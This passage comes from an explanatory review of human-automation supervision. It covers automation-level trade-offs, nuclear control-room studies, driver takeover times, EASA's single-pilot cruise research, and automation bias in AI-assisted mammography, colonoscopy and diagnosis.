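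For each outcome they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. The averages across experiments were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
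| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the other three results are weaker than they look because the tests considered only effects in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double each p-value, and only routine performance would then pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Tau also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. A tau of −0.34 could go with either a trivial or a disastrous loss, so it can't supply a value of r for the formula in the previous section.

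The meta-analysis is best known for distinguishing automation that supports analysis from automation that chooses actions. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better if they had to decide how to respond to it.

The −0.90 appears to rest on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments reported performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students whose aid recommended actions kept their manual skill, and only those whose aid carried out the actions lost some of it. The drop in that experiment came one stage later than the proposed boundary.

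Other experiments give the boundary some support. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes one with a simulated NASA robot arm that is hard to steer by hand. One condition added an orange line showing the path to follow, and another added an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct trials, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People with the autopilot performed best in the normal trials and worst when the automation failed. The line alone also improved performance in normal trials, but reduced it only slightly when the line was wrong.

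*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared levels of automation in a simulated weapons task. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when it did everything. That favours keeping the pilot involved, although a fast response to a monitoring task does not show that pilots would notice if the computer identified the wrong target. In nuclear operations, Hall et al. (2023) found some benefits from computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no embedded controls.

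Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI decision aids often replace a person's analysis when they are supposed to support it, and so risk turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. They base this argument on older automation research, so it does not establish how large the effect is with current AI systems.

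### The dispute over nuclear crews

Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, counted only four of the 18 experiments that used anyone else, and saw little sign of the trade-off in those four. But only one of them, with air traffic controllers, gave a result for performance after a breakdown, and the effect was not significant.

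One of these experiments bears on silent failures. Airline pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wings or tail, using either an aid that only identified the icing or one that also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were correct, but that when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. This is some evidence of the trade-off among professionals.

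Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) then analysed an experiment in which eight licensed crews followed computerised procedures at four degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it will fall.

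Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure software did not. Better software could well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators afterwards which plant readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
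- Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off.

Endsley agreed with most of this but thought the stuck valve was a fair example of what operators face. She also complained that the crews met a similar fault in all four scenarios, so the later faults would hardly have surprised them.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions and added data from two more scenarios. They calculated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but again found none on response time or task performance. On surprise, they later explained that many crews responded to the valve fault late or never worked out the right response, even when they had seen the fault before. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers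 define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. For instance, a flight computer that acts on a false sensor reading may be working exactly as its programmers intended.

The extra data largely resolve the objection about sample size, at least for effects as large as those assumed. The experiment is reasonable evidence that skilled crews can use highly automated procedures without becoming worse at handling a fault in the plant. The objection about what failed is harder to answer, because the experiment doesn't show whether crews would notice if the software skipped a step or reported an open valve as closed, which matters most for a supervisor of automation. The awareness result is weak for the reason Wickens and colleagues give.

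In an earlier nuclear experiment, reported in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect how well participants handled failures, their awareness or their workload. The participants worked alone, and the slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to trained crews.

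Neither side has shown what happens to professional crews when highly automated software fails silently. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the model's application to real workplaces an open issue. Results from novices can sometimes apply to professionals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then validated the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. But those experiments studied common tasks, which are quite different from recovering from an automation failure.

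### Why people miss rare failures

The decline in vigilance that Bainbridge cited is part of the explanation. But rarity can cause misses even if the supervisor stays fully alert. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a gauge reads two standard deviations higher on average during a fault than in normal running, with the same bell-shaped spread in both cases. The supervisor has to pick a reading above which to intervene. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and a fraction p of readings come from faults, the threshold with the lowest expected cost, in standard deviations above the normal average, is

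d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(10p)]/d

where d is the separation between the two averages, here 2. If half of the readings come from faults, this supervisor misses about 2% of them. At one in 100 the figure is 56%, and at one in 1,000 it is 90%. The supervisor has not become careless. When faults are that rare, most high readings are false alarms, and it pays to ignore all but the most extreme. Telling people to try harder won't change this much, but clearer evidence would. If d were 4, the supervisor would miss only about 20% of faults at one in 1,000.

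People also do worst on the first failure they meet. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the acting aid and varied what happened before its final wrong diagnosis. Half had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen a failure. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row beforehand made no significant difference. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong, but seeing it fail seems to have changed their behaviour.

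These experiments probably understate the problem for very reliable machines. In the first life-support experiment, the wrong diagnosis came after two hours and 18 correct ones, whereas a supervisor at work may go years without seeing a failure. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours may be too short for manual skills to fade as they would in a real job. But the students earned €70 whatever happened to the imaginary crew, and people might check more carefully when lives are at stake.

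On the other hand, laboratory failures usually occur at random. Experienced operators can learn that a particular system performs poorly in heavy rain, for example, and watch it more closely then, but a student who meets one unexplained error cannot learn such a pattern. The bias could therefore be in the opposite direction for failures with a recognisable cause.

### Better displays, practice failures and adaptive automation

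If clearer evidence reduces misses, a display that shows what the automation is doing and why should help. Researchers call this transparency. Wickens reports a test with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of the aircraft too close to a third. Ordinary radar screens show traffic from above, which makes conflicts during climbs and descents hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitude.

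Performance fell sharply at the first failure when participants had no side view, but much less when they had one. Participants with the side view also knew more about the traffic, even when the aid was right. Their routine performance was slightly better too, so the side view did not reduce the benefit of automation. The experiment did not test how people perform when less automated aids fail, so it can't show whether transparency removes the trade-off or simply helps everyone.

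Making data available is not enough for transparency. In the life-support experiment, the 11 students who checked everything and still made errors had all the data they needed, but they had to compare several readings in their heads. The side view may have worked because it let controllers see the conflict directly. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

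Another option is to stage failures for practice, though Bainbridge feared this would destroy operators' trust. In the second life-support experiment, trust did drop sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the failure checked 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% among those who had seen no failure. That is encouraging for training, but the experiment lasted only two hours after the early failure, and people might check less after months of correct advice.

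Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the situation or the operator's state. For example, it might give an operator some manual work during a quiet period. The life-support results indirectly support this, since the students got worse only at the skill they had stopped practising. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that adaptive automation would yield general rules for designers, because the best division of work between person and machine could be different in every situation. Adaptive automation also creates more handovers, and people who have been doing something else need time to take back control.

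## Simulator and test-track studies of taking back control

Drivers often have only a few seconds to take back control, while airline pilots in cruise may have several minutes. Researchers have timed both groups in simulators and surprised drivers with obstacles on test tracks.

### From the warning to steady control

Suppose a driver is watching a film while the car drives itself on a motorway, and a takeover request sounds. The driver has to notice it, look at the road, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or steer, act, and then stabilise the car. Some of these steps overlap. For example, the driver can put their hands on the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

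Hands on the wheel are a poor sign that a driver is ready to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get into position hardly varied with the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. But drivers take longer to understand the situation when the traffic is complicated. Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. If the automation disengages before drivers understand the situation, they may have to respond in a rush.

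A conscious input may still be a bad one, since a panicked swerve also turns the wheel more than 2 degrees. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks were so different. In one study, people braked for a red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest average came from people who had a 60-second countdown.

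To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues also compared groups within the same study. The statistically significant differences were:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

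Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their posture first. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and in several of the studies drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. According to Liang and colleagues, a later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that the time available affects both the speed and the quality of takeovers. But extra time eventually stops helping, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

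Handheld devices slow takeovers because drivers have to move their arms back to the driving position. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues suggest banning handheld tasks wherever urgent takeovers are possible. They found no clear effect of age, even though older people usually have slower reactions.

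The overall mean of 2.72 seconds seems too low for a driver's first takeover, because people get faster with practice and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. The mean also leaves out people who never responded. But almost all the studies used simulators, where people may feel less need to hurry, and this could have raised the mean. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

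### Distance and the ten-second warning

At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes another 93 metres, so a typical driver would need about 191 metres between the takeover request and a stationary obstacle.

Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average. Zhang and colleagues reported the spread of study averages, not of individual drivers, so estimating a slow takeover time requires an assumption about how individual times vary. If individual times had the same mean and standard deviation as the study averages and followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would take more than 7.7 seconds. The car would travel 277 metres in that time and need 370 metres in all.

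UN Regulation No. 157 covers motorway systems at SAE level 3, where the user may stop watching the road. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. It may begin sooner if it has a severe fault. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If the request came that far from an obstacle, the typical driver would stop with 170 metres to spare, but the slow driver would hit it at about 40 km/h. The regulation also requires the car to brake for an imminent collision, so even the slow driver should be safe if the car detects the obstacle.

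Ten seconds' warning is enough for most drivers to begin braking, but not for their steering to become stable. Drivers don't get this warning when the system fails silently.

### Eyes on the road, but no response

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when drivers are already watching the road. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

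Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers did not realise they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Of the steps above, they had completed noticing and looking, but had not decided to intervene.

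Driving over a bag can be a reasonable choice, so 28% may overstate the problem. The drivers also knew they were on a test track, where they may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe. The result still matters for driver monitoring, because cameras and sensors can detect where drivers are looking and whether they are holding the wheel, but not whether they expect to have to brake. Crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free level 2 system, have raised similar questions about driver supervision on public roads.

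### Could one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Airliners have at least two pilots, and on long flights they often carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that a crew of two could instead take turns during cruise, with one pilot supervising the autopilot alone while the other sleeps. The sleeping pilot would be the fallback if the first needed help.

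EASA commissioned a study of this idea from a consortium led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, with the German centre DLR running the simulator experiments. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) sets out the manufacturers' case that existing automation already allows one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the second pilot's absence. New aircraft would monitor the flying pilot for signs of incapacitation. Airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights, and pilots would have more opportunities to sleep.

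EASA's guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The proposed solo segments would leave one pilot alone for much longer, 120 to 150 minutes, while the other sleeps. The longer sleep may be more refreshing, but it could also worsen sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking after waking, because the pilot is more likely to reach deep sleep. Earlier literature suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes.

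#### The A320 experiment: waking up to an engine fire

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier tested five crews in an A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, 2025). The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m., the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat.

For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned 150 minutes and had the same fire 40 minutes afterwards, when sleep inertia should have worn off.

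The sleep sensors worked in two of the three crews that had to stop early. The first officers in those crews had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began. The three crews took 1.0 minute on average to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other two crews. They took 6.1 minutes to clear the fire warning, compared with 2.3, but one crew accounted for most of the difference, and the researchers did not consider that step time-critical.

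One of the three first officers felt unfit to act after waking. His captain handled the fire alone and checked his own actions as best he could. This is worrying, but with only three crews, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would happen runs from about 1% to 91%.

Fatigue also affected the pilots who stayed awake to fly alone. Four of the five captains reported high levels of it, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency, a bored and tired flying pilot might be a bigger problem than a colleague who had just woken up. The simulation somewhat exaggerated the fatigue, because the captains couldn't use their normal remedies, such as coffee and snacks. Some of it may also have come from the early start, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no comparison crew with both pilots awake throughout.

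Crews who had to stop the solo segment early said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because the first officer had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain slowed down after the airport closed to give the first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether such consideration for a colleague could lead to unsafe decisions.

The experiment was probably a mild test of sleep inertia. Both sleepers with sensor data woke from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night tends to be harder. Sleep inertia also usually affects accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each, but in ten months of recruiting they found only five crews. They suggested that the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject had put pilots off.

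#### The A350 experiment: deciding without the captain

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies each in an A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became increasingly ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The first officer flew while the captain rested. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar and returned about two minutes after the first officer called them. To allow for sleep inertia, the rules barred them from acting or helping with decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

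In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain. Four of those crews changed their choice of airport once the captain was back on duty. Other first officers waited, including one who kept flying towards Iceland and away from closer airports in Britain, despite the aircraft's "land as soon as possible" warning. First officers therefore had to choose between a quick, unchecked decision and a safer but slower process.

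Five of nine captains in the medical scenario and six of nine in the hydraulic one didn't follow the 15-minute rule and began helping early, for example by calculating landing performance. Several pilots said a fixed waiting period wasn't realistic in an emergency, especially for a captain who is responsible for the flight. They suggested letting pilots judge their own readiness, but Zon and Roelen warn that people who have just woken tend to overestimate it.

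The first officers followed checklists well, and all switched off the correct hydraulic pumps. But one accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this triggered another warning. Three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10 during the hydraulic failures. Pilots said the A350's automation made the task manageable, and that it would have been much harder in an older aircraft. Because the captains had not slept, the experiment shows the effect of separating a crew but not of sleep inertia.

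#### What EASA concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that solo cruise cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. They did not show that it is more dangerous, either. The samples were too small to estimate accident rates, and manufacturers had not disclosed details of some of the systems they planned to use. However, the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a safeguard, and the study identified several risks that the planned systems would have to address.

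Detecting incapacitation is one of them. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and Zon and Roelen found no device that could match this. Subtle incapacitation may be common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes severe tiredness, and it may be too high because pilots chose whether to respond. But a lone pilot would have no colleague to notice severe tiredness or incapacitation.

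Some emergencies also leave a sleeping pilot too little time to wake up and respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask. An automatic emergency descent would help, but the pilot would still need the mask.

A second pilot also catches errors that trigger no alarm. If someone transmits false GPS signals, the aircraft may show the wrong position without any warning. When one pilot is asleep, detection depends on how alert the other is. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours on average, and the pilot on duty would have to wake the other or leave nobody at the controls.

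Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) raise similar medical objections in an article that a US pilots' union hosts on its website. They also argue that data from long flights with extra crew cannot predict how boredom and sleep inertia would affect pilots under this arrangement. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the article agrees with the EASA-commissioned study on incapacitation and toilet breaks.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" with alertness monitoring and tools to reduce workload, and to prove its benefits with two pilots before anyone considers flying with one. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) described the decision as a pause. Work on cockpit AI has continued, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported demonstrations of such systems in Cologne. Opposition to smaller crews has also grown. The ITF, a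 transport workers' federation, announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it had joined a campaign to keep the two-pilot rule.

In the United States, the FAA has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly some small jets, a change affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). According to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), it did so because of fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the operating conditions. These jets have much less automation than a new airliner, so the accidents are weak evidence about solo cruise. The breaches are more relevant, because solo cruise would also depend on crews following special procedures, and most of the A350 captains broke one within minutes.

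### Which flying skills fade

A pilot who is fully awake and understands the problem may still lack practice at flying by hand. Bainbridge predicted that manual skills would fade, but simulator studies suggest that some skills last better than others.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

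In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand, using only basic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

The two results are compatible, since a pilot can keep basic control but lose precision. But neither study measured skill loss directly, because neither followed the same pilots over several years. The long-haul and short-haul pilots also flew different types of aircraft, which could explain part of the gap between them.

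Solo cruise might make the cognitive problem worse, because a bored pilot has more opportunity for mind-wandering and no colleague to talk to about the flight. Pilots in the A320 experiment also worried that junior pilots would have less time to learn from senior ones.

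## Clinical trials and reader studies of supervised medical AI

A pilot or driver who misses a failure usually finds out within minutes, but in medicine it can take years. If software and a radiologist both overlook a small tumour on a screening mammogram, the woman gets a normal result. When the tumour causes symptoms a year later, it may be impossible to tell whether another reader would have seen it. Needless treatment may never be discovered, because a woman treated for a cancer that would never have harmed her will probably believe the treatment saved her life.

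Harm also occurs one patient at a time, so investigators rarely have an accident to examine. Most of the evidence comes from trials, which compare outcomes across many patients, and from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. Researchers can measure the recovery probability directly in a reader study because they know when the AI is wrong, but the readers know that their decisions won't affect any patient.

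### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

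| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This early result shows that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that clinical systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The radiologists also did not read the mammograms unaided for comparison, so they might have found some of the 12 hard anyway. But frequent errors gave them more chances to become suspicious, and in the life-support experiments a single early failure made students much less likely to go along with a later one.

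Later studies used milder errors or real software. In one led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they gave their own rating first, they still changed it to match wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). Rating first therefore gave little protection, although the researchers suggest it as a safeguard.

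False alarms from AI may mislead mainly inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

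Measuring only how accurately doctors read an image can also miss part of the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors saw wrong estimates of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they rated the image correctly, they changed the treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

Experienced readers seem more vulnerable to an AI's missed cancers than to its false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same ones with commercial AI software. On 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On another 14 cases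 where the software raised a false alarm, they did better with the AI than without it.

Readers' detection of cancers that the software missed fell from about 71% to 39%. The overall effect in ordinary screening depends on how often the software misses a cancer. Suppose, hypothetically, that its prompts raise a reader's detection of the cancers it flags from 80% to 95%, and that its misses reduce detection as much as Taib and colleagues measured. The reader would then find more cancers overall if the software flagged more than about 68% of them. A system can therefore make readers worse at catching its mistakes and still help patients on balance. In a study that the Radiological Society of North America describes, 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with ordinary AI support than without it.

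### Attempts to reduce the bias

Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Pesapane's team tested a related idea, a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 18% of readings when they saw the advice first, half the rate without heatmaps. But they had already read the same images twice before the heatmap round, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

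Training alone doesn't prevent physicians from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly less well than those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

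*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of warnings on individual cases. Seventy-two trained physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

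The traffic light combined ratings from three other language models. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make them too. Several models may make the same error when it arises naturally, and the light could then turn green for bad advice.

### One reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two readers and helped them find suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. That implies an average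 of 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% fall in workload the trial measured.

| Outcome | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening clears) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

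Interval cancers are cancers that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so Gommers and colleagues narrowly ruled out a 20% increase, as they had set out to do.

The trial's sensitivity figures correspond to the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 1.4 more screening cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity just as much as finding a deadly one. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

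The Swedish trial is good evidence that a screening programme can remove the second reader from most scans, but it did not test removing both readers. When the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the scan loses its second reader, and the remaining one may also be less watchful, as in Taib and colleagues' study. The software's benefits in the trial seem to have at least made up for such losses. But the trial changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show how many more cancers two readers with AI would have found.

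*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* used Australian mammograms in a simulation and found that automation bias worsened screening with several readers but improved it with one. A likely reason is that readers who all follow the software no longer check each other independently, while a single reader can benefit from deferring to software that is more accurate than they are.

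Results from elsewhere are mostly similar. In a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women were recalled for more tests. Results may also depend on the software and the hospital. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports an evaluation by radiologists in Derby, England, in which AI software recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

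### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by about eight percentage points.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI. Four Polish centres had introduced AI software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations unaided. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval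 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the centres became busier while it ran. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent searching, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

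Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, as could weaker performance by the doctors if the software only partly made up for it.

Even if the AI caused the fall in detection, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. Such a lapse might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. It may also have done limited harm, because the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

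The finding could still affect how researchers interpret trials of the software. If using AI on some days makes doctors less careful on days without it, the unaided group will perform worse than doctors do in ordinary practice, and the AI's benefit will look larger than it is.

### When the AI does better without the doctor

Most combinations of a doctor and an AI system don't outperform both of them alone, though they could in principle if the two make different mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

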